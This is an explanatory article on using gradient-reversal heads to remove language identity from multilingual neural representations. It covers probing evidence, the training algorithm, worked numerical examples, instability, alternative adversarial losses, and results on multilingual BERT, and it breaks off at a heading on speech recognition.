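# Adversarial probing with gradient-reversal heads: removing language identity from neural representations, and what the removal shows

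## What is language identity in a representation, and why would one remove it?

A gradient-reversal head is a small classifier that researchers attach to a neural network during training to remove specific information from it. The classifier learns to recognise an unwanted label, such as an author's gender or the language of a text. The network receives the classifier's training signal with the sign flipped, so it learns to make the label harder to recognise. Researchers may want to remove language because a simple classifier can predict it very accurately from a multilingual model's internal representations, and because it is easily confused with whatever else they want to measure there.

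A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates every token's vector using the tokens around it. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, has 16 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. A token's vector at a given layer is its representation at that layer. The part of a network that turns an input into a representation is called the encoder. To get one vector for a whole sentence, researchers average its token vectors or use the vector of a single token, often the last.

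Nobody can read such a vector by eye, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes a representation as input and predicts a label. A linear probe computes a score w<sub>k</sub> · h + b<sub>k</sub> for each label k, where h is the representation, w<sub>k</sub> is a list of weights and b<sub>k</sub> is a constant. It then outputs the label with the highest score. Researchers usually fit the weights by logistic regression on a training set of labelled examples, then measure the probe's accuracy on a separate test set. Accuracy is informative only when compared with chance, the accuracy of guessing without the representation, which is 50% for two equally common labels and 10% for ten.

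Suppose someone collects 2,000 comments to train a probe for toxic text, half in English and half in Spanish. Of the English comments, 900 are toxic, compared with only 100 of the Spanish ones. A probe that detects only language, and labels every English comment toxic and every Spanish comment non-toxic, is right about 900 comments in each language. Its accuracy is 90%, against a chance level of 50%. It also scores about 90% on a test set held out from the 2,000 comments, because the test set has the same imbalance. Its accuracy drops to 50% only on new comments in which toxicity is equally common in both languages. Language is a confound here, meaning a label that is correlated with the one under study and that a probe may use instead.

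Real datasets show this pattern. *Model and Evaluation* (2023), a paper on fairness in multilingual text classification, uses a hate-speech dataset of tweets in English, Italian, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. The Polish tweets come from the most popular accounts, while the others were collected at random, and the share of hateful tweets differs between languages. Dialects within one language can show a similar pattern. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) reports that classifiers trained on hate-speech and abusive-language datasets flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets in almost every comparison. The paper suggests this happened because harmless features of the dialect coincided with negative labels in the training data.

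### How easily a probe can read language

The toxicity probe can go wrong in this way only if the representation carries language identity, meaning whatever in it allows a classifier to predict the input's language. Representations in current models carry language identity at nearly every depth anyone has checked.

The broadest evidence comes from Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. They took 1,012 sentences, each available in ten languages, including Arabic and Turkish, and trained a logistic-regression probe at each layer on 80% of the data. On the remaining 20%, the probes identified the language at least 96% of the time at every layer of every model, compared with 10% by chance. The models had between 125 million and 14 billion parameters and included the Qwen3 family, SmolLM3,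 BLOOM, XGLM and OPT. OPT's training text was overwhelmingly English, so a high score on this test doesn't show that a model is good at many languages.

Language identity can lie outside the directions along which vectors vary most. In the middle layers of Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models, Holmström and colleagues found that almost all the variation between vectors ran along two directions. A probe restricted to those directions identified the language no better than chance, while a probe on everything else scored 96–99%. A two-dimensional plot of the main variation would therefore have made the models seem to have dropped language identity.

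Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, probed all 268 layers of six models to distinguish English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese. Before the first layer, accuracy was around 20%, which is chance for five languages. After it, each model's average was between 93% and 99.8%. Accuracy probably jumped because they probed only the last token of each sentence. Until a layer mixes in information from the neighbouring words, a full stop has the same representation after a French sentence as after a German one. Averaged over all layers, accuracy ranged from 85.5% in GPT-OSS-20B, where it was particularly low for Chinese, to 96.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. A more flexible, non-linear probe added little. In Kim and Lee (2026), *Language Directions in Multilingual LLMs*, its accuracy was within half a percentage point of the linear probe's for five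 of the six models.

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, found that a logistic-regression probe could identify a sentence's language throughout the layers of Llama 3.2 1B. They used about 200 languages, with 5,000 sentences for each, and scored the probe by macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed sentences and false guesses and weighs all languages equally. The score was 0.91 at the first layer, dipped slightly after the early layers, and never fell below 0.88. The results show no language-free zone in the middle layers, where many researchers had come to think that models work with concepts and language matters little.

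This doesn't quite refute the older picture. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering the language in which a model answers, places most language-specific structure in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between roughly layers 16 and 32, whereas Kim and Lee could read language from the closely related Llama-3.1-8B after a single layer. Both results can be true because a linear probe needs only a small difference that is consistent across examples, and such a difference can be present long before the vectors group strongly by language. The probing results do rule out the assumption that a middle layer is safe to use for the toxicity probe because language is no longer there.

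Language identity also depends on context, not only on the spelling of the input. Martins and Dunn collected 70 strings that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana". When they put a clearly Spanish or clearly Portuguese sentence in front, the ambiguous string's vector moved, even though its words were unchanged and the added sentence was left out of the average. Some of what a language probe picks up may still be script, tokenization or subject matter, as *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) warns about methods of this kind.

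### Language neutrality and language confusion

People who want language out of a representation can mean two different things by it. Tanti, van der Plas and colleagues (2021), in *On the Language-specificity of Multilingual BERT and the Impact of Fine-tuning*, gave the two meanings separate names. A representation is language-neutral if a text and its translation get the same vector or nearly the same one. It shows language confusion if the vector does not allow anyone to identify the language. (Other authors use "language confusion" for a model that answers in the wrong language, which is a separate matter.)

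Gradient reversal pushes for confusion. The language head knows nothing about which sentences are translations of each other, and the encoder gets no reward for putting translations together. A toy version of the toxicity example, with vectors of two numbers and all four kinds of text equally common, shows how far apart the two properties can be:

| Text | Vector |
|---|---|
| English insult | (1, 0) |
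| English greeting | (0, 1) |
| Spanish insult | (0, 1) |
| Spanish greeting | (1, 0) |

The vector (1, 0) is equally likely to represent an English insult or a Spanish greeting. The vector (0, 1) is also equally likely to come from either language, so no classifier can identify the language with better than 50% accuracy. Yet each text is as far as possible from its translation, and a toxicity probe trained on the English rows would get every Spanish text wrong.

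Tanti and colleagues describe confusion as the weaker of the two requirements. This is true if translations get identical vectors and the texts in each language have the same mix of content, but not if the vectors are merely close. For example, suppose insults and greetings have the same vectors in both languages, except for an added third number that is 0 for English and 0.01 for Spanish. Translations then nearly coincide, but a linear probe can still identify the language every time from the third number. So in practice, evidence for either property does not establish the other.

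Before any scrubbing, current models have neither. Besides the probe results, there is evidence from Martins and Dunn, who compared 400,000 European Parliament sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French. At the first, eighth and last layers, 98–99% of the sentences were closer to their own language's average vector than to either of the other two, even though the content was the same in all three languages.

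### Three reasons to remove it

The most common reason to remove language identity is to help a classifier transfer to languages without labelled data. Labels for toxicity are plentiful in English and scarce in most other languages. In *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) describe a standard task that provides English labels for training and tests on Spanish, Italian, Turkish, French, Portuguese and Russian. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) fits a probe for harmful requests on English alone, scores it on other languages, and finds that it gets worse for languages with fewer resources once the harmless examples are difficult. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*, also found consistently lower probe accuracy for smaller languages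 than for languages with a lot of training text. Researchers hope that a classifier that cannot rely on peculiarities of English will have to use features that other languages share. Success here means better accuracy on the unlabelled languages, however much language information remains in the vectors.

Someone who suspects that a toxicity probe relies on language has a different aim, which is to rule out that confound. They remove language from the representation, retrain the toxicity probe, and check whether it still works. This rules out the confound only if a fresh classifier, trained after the removal, cannot predict language from unseen examples and the toxicity probe still beats chance by a good margin. A little leftover language information is harmless for transfer, but it undermines this argument because the toxicity probe might be relying on it. A failure is also hard to interpret,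 because the toxicity probe may have been relying on language all along, or the removal may have destroyed real information about toxicity.

The last reason to remove language identity is to test whether a model relies on it for a task. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) did this for models that match images with text in many languages. A linear erasure method reduced a linear language classifier to chance, and the models' success at finding the right image or text changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points. This is decent evidence that the matching does not depend on language information that a linear classifier can use. The evidence does not extend to non-linear traces. After an attempt to remove those as well, a new classifier still recovered the language at least 65% of the time, and the paper calls this part inconclusive. A clean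 test would have to remove all the language information and damage nothing else, since leftover language information could keep performance unchanged and damage could lower it.

### Training the encoder or training an adapter

Researchers attach the reversed language head in two places, and the choice affects what they can conclude.

In one set-up, the flipped signal reaches the whole encoder, so scrubbing changes the model itself. Tanti and colleagues did this with multilingual BERT, attaching a classifier for 33 languages while they trained the encoder on grammatical tagging or on judging whether one sentence follows from another. In another version, they stopped the classifier's signal before it reached the encoder, so the classifier acted as an ordinary probe, measuring language information without changing the encoder. In *UniBERT*, Avram, Lupaşcu and colleagues (2025) aimed for better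 transfer by including an adversarial classifier over 107 languages in the basic training of small encoders, with 19 to 87 million parameters. They flipped the sign of the classifier's loss instead of inserting a gradient-reversal layer, for much the same purpose.

The other set-up freezes the model and trains only an adapter, a small set of layers on top of it. *LASE* (Menta, 2026) used this set-up on speech. A system that recognises speakers should give one voice the same vector in Hindi and in English, but in a widely used encoder the typical similarity between two clips of the same synthetic voice was 0.927 within a language and 0.845 across languages. Menta froze a speech model called WavLM and added a two-layer adapter with a reversed head for four languages. A second training objective pulled the vectors for clips of the same voice together, whatever their language. This objective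 promotes something like neutrality, with voice in place of meaning, while the reversed head promotes confusion. Training took about 17 minutes on one graphics card.

For the toxicity probe, an adapter allows a cleaner comparison than retraining the whole encoder, because the underlying representation is the same before and after scrubbing. However, the language information remains available to anything that uses the frozen model's representation directly. Retraining the encoder changes what the model computes, but it produces a new model. Even if a toxicity probe works on the new model, the original probe may still have relied on language information.

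## How does a gradient-reversal head work?

A gradient-reversal head works the same way on a whole encoder as on an adapter, so "encoder" here means whichever part the reversed gradient updates.

The method comes from domain adaptation, where researchers train a classifier on one kind of data and use it on another kind for which they have no labels. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, took labelled images of handwritten digits and unlabelled images of digits blended into colour photographs. A network trained on the plain digits alone classified 57.5% of the blended ones correctly. They then added a second classifier, which learned to tell the two kinds of image apart, and reversed its training signal. Accuracy rose to 81.5%, compared with 98.9% for a network trained on labelled blended images. The method failed when the unlabelled images were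 photographs of house numbers, which differ more from the plain digits.

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, justify the method with an older theorem, which puts an upper limit on a classifier's error on the unlabelled data. Apart from terms that shrink as the datasets grow, the limit is the sum of three numbers:

- the classifier's error on the labelled data
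- a measure of how well classifiers of the same type can tell the two kinds of data apart
- the smallest combined error that any one such classifier could have on both kinds.

Reversal lowers the second number but not the third. In the earlier toy table, an English insult had the same vector as a Spanish greeting, so any classifier's error rates on the two languages added up to 100%, and the theorem guaranteed nothing.

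To remove language identity, researchers train the head to distinguish languages instead of kinds of image. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2016) did this early on in *Adversarial Deep Averaging Networks for Cross-Lingual Sentiment Classification*, training on English reviews with their star ratings and Chinese reviews without theirs. More recently, Avram, Barbu Mititelu and Cercel (2023) applied the original update rules to multilingual encoders used to detect Romanian idioms and other fixed expressions, in *Romanian Multiword Expression Detection Using Multilingual Adversarial Training and Lateral Inhibition*.

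### The algorithm, step by step

Suppose the toxicity project has labelled English comments and unlabelled Spanish ones. Each round of training has four steps.

1. **Forward pass.** The encoder turns a batch of comments, half of them English, into representations h. The task head predicts toxicity from h for the English comments, and the language head predicts the language from h for all of them. A gradient-reversal layer sits between the encoder and the language head. In this direction it passes h on unchanged.
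2. **Two losses.** Each head has a cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability it gave to the right answer, averaged over the comments. The loss is 0 for a head that is certain and right, and 0.69 for one that always gives the right answer a probability of one half. (All logarithms here are natural.)
3. **Backward pass.** Backpropagation works back from the losses and computes a gradient for every parameter, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose. When the gradient of the language loss reaches the reversal layer, the layer multiplies it by −λ and passes it on to the encoder.
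4. **Updates.** Every parameter takes a small step against the gradient that reached it. With μ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and θ for the parameters of each part:

task head: θ<sub>task</sub> ← θ<sub>task</sub> − μ · ∂L<sub>task</sub>/∂θ<sub>task</sub>

language head: θ<sub>lang</sub> ← θ<sub>lang</sub> − μ · ∂L<sub>lang</sub>/∂θ<sub>lang</sub>

encoder: θ<sub>enc</sub> ← θ<sub>enc</sub> − μ · (∂L<sub>task</sub>/∂θ<sub>enc</sub> − λ · ∂L<sub>lang</sub>/∂θ<sub>enc</sub>)

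With a plus sign in front of λ, this would be ordinary training on two tasks, and the encoder would learn to make language easier to predict. The position of the sign change also matters. Subtracting λ · L<sub>lang</sub> from the total loss and minimising the result over all parameters would train the language head to give wrong answers, so its gradients would no longer help the encoder remove language information. Because the reversal layer sits below the head, the head still learns to detect language while the encoder learns to make it harder to detect.

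Ganin and Lempitsky define the layer by R(h) = h and dR/dh = −λI, where I is the identity matrix. No real function can satisfy both equations, but the layer is easy to implement because deep-learning libraries let programmers specify the forward and backward passes separately. The updates search for a saddle point of L<sub>task</sub> − λ · L<sub>lang</sub>, where neither the encoder nor the task head can lower this quantity by changing its own parameters, and the language head cannot raise it by changing its own.

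Early in training the language head is still poor and its gradient is mostly noise, so Ganin and Lempitsky raised λ gradually:

λ<sub>p</sub> = 2 / (1 + e<sup>−10p</sup>) − 1

Here p is the fraction of training completed. λ starts at 0, reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 at the halfway point, then stays close to 1. They did not tune this schedule. In the later paper, Ganin and colleagues give a version of the updates in which λ also scales the adversarial head's steps. With this schedule, that would stop the head from learning at the start, when its improvement matters most for the encoder. In their deep networks, they therefore applied the schedule only to the encoder and trained the head at full strength throughout.

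No value of λ suits every task. *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2017) used a λ of 8 to remove the source language in machine translation and 1 to remove age or gender from financial and health data. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tried values from 0.5 to 5 on tweets. With values above 5, training on the main task became so unstable that accuracy never exceeded the 50% expected from guessing.

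### One update with numbers

An encoder with two parameters, a and b, is enough to show the effect. It outputs a single number, h = a·m + b·l, where m is +1 for a toxic text and −1 for a harmless one, and l is +1 for English and −1 for Spanish. Initially a = 0.5 and b = 1, so h depends more on language than on toxicity. The language head gives English the probability σ(w·h), and the task head gives "toxic" the probability σ(v·h), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) and both w and v start at 1. λ is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. For simplicity, all four combinations of language and toxicity are equally common, and every text has a toxicity label.

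| Text | h | Probability given to the right language | Probability given to the right toxicity label |
|---|---|---|---|
| English insult | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| English greeting | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Spanish insult | −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Spanish greeting | −1.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The language head is right about all four texts and the task head about only two. Averaged over the texts, the gradient of the language loss with respect to b is −0.28, so a larger b would make language easier to predict. The gradient of the task loss with respect to b is +0.22, because language gets in the way of reading toxicity. The encoder's update is

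b ← 1 − 0.1 · (0.22 − 1 · (−0.28)) = 0.95

Without the reversal, the two gradients would nearly cancel, and b would rise slightly, to 1.006. With the reversal, the same step raises a from 0.5 to 0.55, partly because a larger share of meaning in h also makes language harder to detect. The language head gets better at predicting language, and w rises from 1 to 1.02.

If training continues like this, b reaches zero after about 20 updates. Since w is still positive then, b overshoots to about −0.4 before drifting back.

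### What an ideal language head would achieve

The case for the method rests on what happens when the language head is as good as it can possibly be. Write L for the language, p(L|h) for the true probability of each language among texts with representation h, and q(L|h) for the head's estimate. The head's average loss then splits into two parts:

E[−log q(L|h)] = H(L|h) + E[KL(p(L|h) ‖ q(L|h))]

The conditional entropy H(L|h) is the uncertainty about the language that remains once we know h. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the head's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only when the two agree, so the best possible head outputs the true probabilities, and its loss is exactly H(L|h).

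The mutual information between h and L, which measures how much h reveals about the language, is

I(h; L) = H(L) − H(L|h)

H(L) depends only on the mix of languages in the data, so the encoder cannot change it. It is log 2 = 0.69 for two equally common languages and log 33 = 3.50 for 33. An encoder that maximises the loss of the best possible head maximises H(L|h), and so minimises the mutual information. If H(L|h) reaches H(L), the mutual information is zero, and no classifier can predict the language from h better than by guessing. In the toy encoder this happens at b = 0.

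Xie and colleagues derive this result with the task head included. When the label is unrelated to the unwanted attribute, the encoder can remove the attribute without reducing task performance. When the two are correlated, as in the example where 90% of the English comments were toxic, the goals conflict and the weight λ sets the balance between them.

The derivation assumes that the head can represent any function, returns to its optimum after every change to the encoder, and learns from unlimited data. A real language head is a small network that takes one step per batch on a finite corpus, so its KL term is not zero. The encoder can therefore raise the language loss in two ways. It can remove language information from h, which raises H(L|h), or it can encode that information in a form the current head decodes incorrectly, which raises only the KL term.

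### A head that is confidently wrong

Without meaning, the toy encoder is h = b·l. If b has gone from 1 to −1 while w is still 1, English texts have h = −1 and Spanish texts have h = +1. The head gets every text wrong and gives the right language a probability of only 0.27. Its loss is 1.31, almost twice the loss of a head that guesses. But h still identifies the language perfectly, because swapping the head's answers would make them all correct. H(L|h) is therefore 0, so the whole 1.31 comes from the KL term.

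A language loss above H(L) therefore means that the head is lagging behind the encoder, because the best possible head never has a loss that high. A loss equal to H(L) is ambiguous, because some of it may still come from the KL term. Ganin and Lempitsky suggested judging a run by whether it had low task error and high adversarial-head error, which they found went with good transfer. This is a poor test of removal, because Elazar and Goldberg had adversarial heads that stayed at chance while new classifiers still predicted the attribute they were meant to remove.

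### Updates that circle

The overshoot in the numerical example can become an endless cycle. This happens, for example, when the encoder is still h = b·l, there is no task head, λ is 1, and training starts from b = 1 and w = 0. The head learns that English texts have positive values, so w rises, and the reversed gradient then lowers b. When b reaches 0, h contains no language information, but w is by then about 1, its highest value, so the gradient keeps pushing b below zero. Language is now back in h with its sign reversed, so w starts to fall, and the same steps repeat with opposite signs.

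Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) used the same game, apart from a constant in the loss, to study generative adversarial networks (GANs) in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* In a GAN, one network makes artificial data and another learns to distinguish them from real data. They proved that with infinitely small steps b² + w² stays constant, so the two parameters move around a circle and never reach its centre. With finite steps, simultaneous updates spiral outwards, however low the learning rate. When the two networks took turns, the parameters moved in stable cycles. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) shows that the parameters also circle under a newer GAN objective unless one adds a penalty.

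Real training doesn't have to go this badly. Once h includes meaning again, a head with a large w treats differences in meaning as differences in language. Near b = 0 this raises the head's loss, so training the head moves w back towards zero and the parameters spiral inwards, as they did in the four-text example. Mescheder and colleagues likewise trace the problem to data that lie on a thin surface within the space of possible vectors, where nothing corrects the head's slope in the directions leading off that surface. Penalizing the slope solves the problem in their game. For the toy head, this means penalizing large values of w.

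Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, analysed gradient reversal itself, with the encoder and both heads as three players. Near an equilibrium, the parameters both rotate around it and decay towards it. If the rotation rate β is larger than the decay rate α, gradient descent settles only when the learning rate is below 2α/(β² − α²). In their numerical example α is 3 and β is about 99, so the limit is about 0.0006. (The paper prints 0.0062, ten times what its formula gives.)

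Acuna and colleagues replaced gradient descent with a Runge–Kutta method, which in its simplest form averages the gradient at the current point with the gradient at the point where an ordinary step would land. On a benchmark that goes from computer-generated to real images, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 73.8%. With a more recent adversarial loss, it rose from 72.9% to 76.4% in about a third of the iterations, although each iteration took up to twice as long. These are useful gains in transfer, but Acuna and colleagues did not train new classifiers to check how much information about the domain was left.

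Most people who train language heads use simpler fixes. Chen and colleagues noticed that their encoder learned faster than the language head, so in their gradient-reversal version they set λ to zero for all but one in every k batches, which gave the head time to catch up. A bad choice of k could lower accuracy substantially. A single unusual example can produce a very large gradient. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a paper on speech synthesis, describes earlier work that capped the gradient for this reason. In *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018), Moyer, Gao and colleagues dropped the adversary and directly minimised an upper bound on the mutual information.

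### Other losses for the encoder

In gradient reversal, the language head always trains on ordinary cross-entropy, but the encoder can train on a loss other than the negative of that cross-entropy. The choice of encoder loss matters most when the head predicts the wrong language, and having more languages increases the number of wrong predictions it can make.

In one common alternative, the encoder minimises −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the head gives to the right language. With two languages, this is the same as training the encoder towards swapped language labels. Ganin and Lempitsky considered this version because it gives a stronger gradient early in training, when p is close to 1, but it made no significant difference in their experiments.

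Solovyev, Liu and Niehues (2024), in *Language-Independent Representations Improve Zero-Shot Summarization*, point out a flaw in the standard adversarial loss. Suppose the head assigns nearly all its probability to Portuguese when the comment is in Spanish. Then p, the probability it assigns to Spanish, is close to 0, and so is the loss. The encoder gets almost no signal, even though the representation may still clearly identify the comment as Spanish. After training a summarisation model with this loss, they could still recover the source language easily.

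Their own loss pushes the head's output towards a uniform distribution, with equal probability for every language. They minimise the KL divergence between the two, which is the same as maximising the output's entropy. Tanti and colleagues had already tried entropy maximisation on multilingual BERT, in alternating phases of one epoch (one pass through the training data). In the first phase, they trained only the language classifier. In the second, they trained the encoder and the task head, with a loss that also pushed the language classifier's output towards uniform. Their printed formula is the sum of −log p over all languages, which is not quite the negative entropy they describe. Both are lowest when the output is uniform, but they behave differently when the classifier is very confident.

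Suppose there are four languages, and the head gives a Spanish comment a 99% probability of being Portuguese and splits the remaining 1% equally among the other three. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the encoder to raise or lower the head's score for Portuguese.

| Loss that the encoder minimises | Push on the score for Portuguese |
|---|---|
| Reversed cross-entropy, log p | +0.99 |
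| −log(1 − p) | +0.003 |
| Negative entropy of the output | −0.06 |
| −log p averaged over all four languages | −0.74 |

Reversed cross-entropy makes the head's mistake worse, and −log(1 − p) leaves it unchanged. Only the two losses with a uniform target correct it, and the entropy version does so weakly. Both still depend on the current head, whose output may be uniform only because it cannot extract information that another classifier could. The experiments don't establish which loss is better. Solovyev and colleagues' balanced loss removed more language information than the standard one, but in one of Tanti and colleagues' two tasks, a retrained classifier recovered far more language information after entropy maximisation than after gradient reversal.

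Alternating phases give the language head a whole epoch to approach its optimum, but the drawback is that the encoder then trains for an epoch against a head that no longer changes. Xie and colleagues considered both alternating and simultaneous training, and chose simultaneous training with a reversal layer, reasoning that it keeps the encoder and the adversary in step.

### A Wasserstein critic

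Chen and colleagues replaced the language classifier in their main model with a critic, a network that gives each text a score with no upper or lower limit. The critic learns to make the average score for English texts exceed the average for Chinese texts by as much as possible, and the encoder learns to shrink the difference. They clipped all the critic's weights to between −0.01 and 0.01 to stop it from just inflating its scores. The difference in average scores then approximates, up to a constant factor, the Wasserstein distance between the two languages, which is roughly the average distance the English vectors would have to move to become the Chinese ones.

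With the encoder h = b·l, the two languages sit at +b and −b, so the distance between them is 2b when b is positive and shrinks steadily as b falls. Mutual information stays at its maximum of 0.69 for every b except 0, where it drops to zero. Lowering b would therefore show no progress against a perfect classifier until b reached 0, whereas a good critic would measure the shrinking distance along the way.

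For the same reason, training the critic thoroughly does no harm, and Chen and colleagues updated it five times for each encoder update. They compared the critic with gradient reversal on 40 combinations of λ and k, the setting that coordinates the two networks. The critic gave higher accuracy on Chinese reviews and was less sensitive to these settings. *MSMO-ABSA* (2025), a multilingual method for finding opinions about particular product features, follows their design and cites the instability of the gradient-reversal version.

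Training with a critic may not converge. In Mescheder and colleagues' game, a Wasserstein critic with a fixed number of updates per round also failed to converge. A critic also compares only two languages at a time, so covering every pair among 33 languages would take 528 comparisons, whereas a single classifier can handle all 33.

A more basic problem is that a small Wasserstein distance doesn't rule out language as a confound. In the earlier example, where translations differ only by 0.01 in a third number, the distance is just 0.01, so the encoder has little to gain from reducing it further, even though the language is still fully readable.

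## How well has it removed language identity from multilingual models?

Gradient reversal has usually removed some language information but rarely all of it. When researchers trained a new language classifier afterwards, its score sometimes fell by one percentage point and sometimes to almost nothing, and the largest drops are the hardest to trust. The most detailed measurements date from 2020 and 2021 and concern multilingual BERT, which newer models have overtaken. Recent work with reversed language heads is mostly on speech, and much of it does not measure what the heads removed.

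### Further training of multilingual BERT

In *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020) continued multilingual BERT's original training to predict masked words, using Wikipedia sentences in 73 languages. They attached two linear heads for predicting language, with reversed gradients, to each of the 12 layers. One head probably took the mean-pooled vector (the average of the token vectors) and the other the [CLS] vector, for the special token that BERT places at the start of every text.

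They then trained new linear classifiers to identify the language, a task where chance accuracy is 1.4%. They also tested retrieval, or finding a sentence's translation among 3,000 candidates by picking the closest vector. The retrieval figures are averages over all pairings of six languages, and every figure comes from the best-scoring layer.

| | [CLS], before | [CLS], after | Mean-pooled, before | Mean-pooled, after |
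|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language identification | 93.5% | 79.6% | 96.0% | 95.1% |
| Retrieval | 63.9% | 54.9% | 77.6% | 75.5% |
| Retrieval after a fitted linear map | 91.5% | 69.7% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

The [CLS] vector lost some language information and the mean-pooled vector lost almost none. The training task probably explains this difference. To fill a gap in a Finnish sentence, the encoder has to produce a Finnish word, so the token vectors must carry the language despite the reversed gradient. BERT originally used the [CLS] vector to judge whether one sentence follows another, but Libovický and colleagues dropped that task from the further training. The encoder could therefore damage the [CLS] vector without doing much worse at the remaining task, and it seems to have done so. For the last row of the table, they used a small set of translated sentences to fit a linear map from each language's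 vectors to the English ones. Even with this map, retrieval from the [CLS] vector fell by more than 20 points, so the vector had lost meaning along with language.

Dropping the sentence-order task may also have lowered the language score. Libovický and colleagues suspect that this task had encouraged BERT to store the language, because two neighbouring sentences are nearly always in the same language. They did not train a comparison model without the reversed heads, so their results don't show how much of the fall from 93.5% to 79.6% is due to reversal.

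Reversal brought no benefit elsewhere. When the token vectors were used to match words with their translations, scores for the five language pairs changed by at most one point in either direction. Good retrieval evidently doesn't require the input's language to be hard to identify. Another encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, retrieved translations much better than multilingual BERT (88.3% against 77.6% with mean-pooled vectors), although the language was almost as easy to identify from its vectors, at 95.0%.

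### Fine-tuning on English labels

A year later, Tanti and colleagues fine-tuned multilingual BERT with gradient reversal, using task labels for English text only. They tested the model on part-of-speech tagging in 33 languages and on natural language inference (judging whether one text follows from another) in 15.

After fine-tuning, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new one-layer classifier to identify the 33 languages from its last layer. They trained the classifier on Wikipedia paragraphs and tested it on other Wikipedia paragraphs and on the task's test data. The tables show macro F1 in per cent for the task and for language identification, including results for the original encoder and for entropy maximisation, the alternative to gradient reversal.

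| Tagging | Original encoder | Ordinary fine-tuning | Reversal | Entropy maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 51.2 | 59.6 | 53.5 | 56.8 |
| Language, task test data | 78.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Language, Wikipedia | 59.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.1 |

| Inference | Original encoder | Ordinary fine-tuning | Reversal | Entropy maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 29.7 | 66.3 | 62.2 | 62.1 |
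| Language, task test data | 49.8 | 39.2 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Language, Wikipedia | 97.0 | 97.2 | 1.5 | 54.3 |

On tagging, ordinary fine-tuning had already lowered the language score to 0.3, so reversal had almost nothing left to remove by this measure. On inference, ordinary fine-tuning left the language of Wikipedia paragraphs as easy to identify as before, while reversal cut the score from 97.2 to 1.5, which at face value is nearly complete removal. But reversal lowered task performance by 6.1 points on tagging and 4.1 on inference.

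Some of that loss may come from the training settings rather than from removing language identity. Tanti and colleagues chose the settings by random search, which gave the encoder a much lower learning rate in the reversal runs, a hundredth of the ordinary rate for tagging and a tenth for inference. All runs lasted five epochs, so the encoders trained with reversal may have learned less.

### Scores below random guessing

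Several of these language scores are too low to be the result of random guessing. With 33 equally common languages, a random guesser has a precision and a recall of 1/33 for each language, so its macro F1 is 3.0%. A classifier that names the same language for every input scores even lower. For that language its recall is 1 and its precision is 1/33, which gives

F1 = 2 · (1/33) / (1 + 1/33) = 2/34 = 5.9%

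For the other 32 languages F1 is zero, so the average is 5.9% / 33, or about 0.2%. The tagging scores of 0.1% are therefore close to those of a classifier that gives the same answer for every token. The Wikipedia data have equal numbers of paragraphs per language but not of tokens, so the exact figure depends on which language the classifier names. A classifier that guessed at random among 11 of the 33 languages would score 1.5%.

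A classifier can collapse in this way when the vectors contain no language information, because tiny accidental differences between its scores for the languages then determine every answer. It can also collapse because its own training failed, in which case the vectors may still contain that information. Tanti and colleagues interpret the low scores as a loss of language information. Their other results suggest that failed training played a part, although they do not draw this inference themselves.

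The main evidence comes from clustering. Tanti and colleagues clustered the vectors without using language labels and measured how well the clusters matched the languages, from 0 to 100%. On the inference test data, the match was 35.1% for the original encoder, 6.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 18.8% after reversal. These test texts are translations of the same sentences, so differences in subject matter can't explain the match. The vectors were more clearly grouped by language after reversal than after ordinary fine-tuning, yet the classifier scored only 1.3 after reversal, compared with 39.2 after ordinary fine-tuning. On Wikipedia, the match after reversal was 12.2%, about the same as the 11.7% for the original encoder, on which the classifier had scored 97.0.

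The classifier's settings are another reason for doubt. Tanti and colleagues tuned them for the task and reused them for language identification. After ordinary fine-tuning on tagging, the language classifier trained with a learning rate of 0.1, the highest value in the search and 100 times the rate used with the original encoder. A rate that high can easily stop a classifier from learning, so even the fall from 78.3 to 0.3, which involved no adversary, may reveal little about the encoder.

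### Speech recognition

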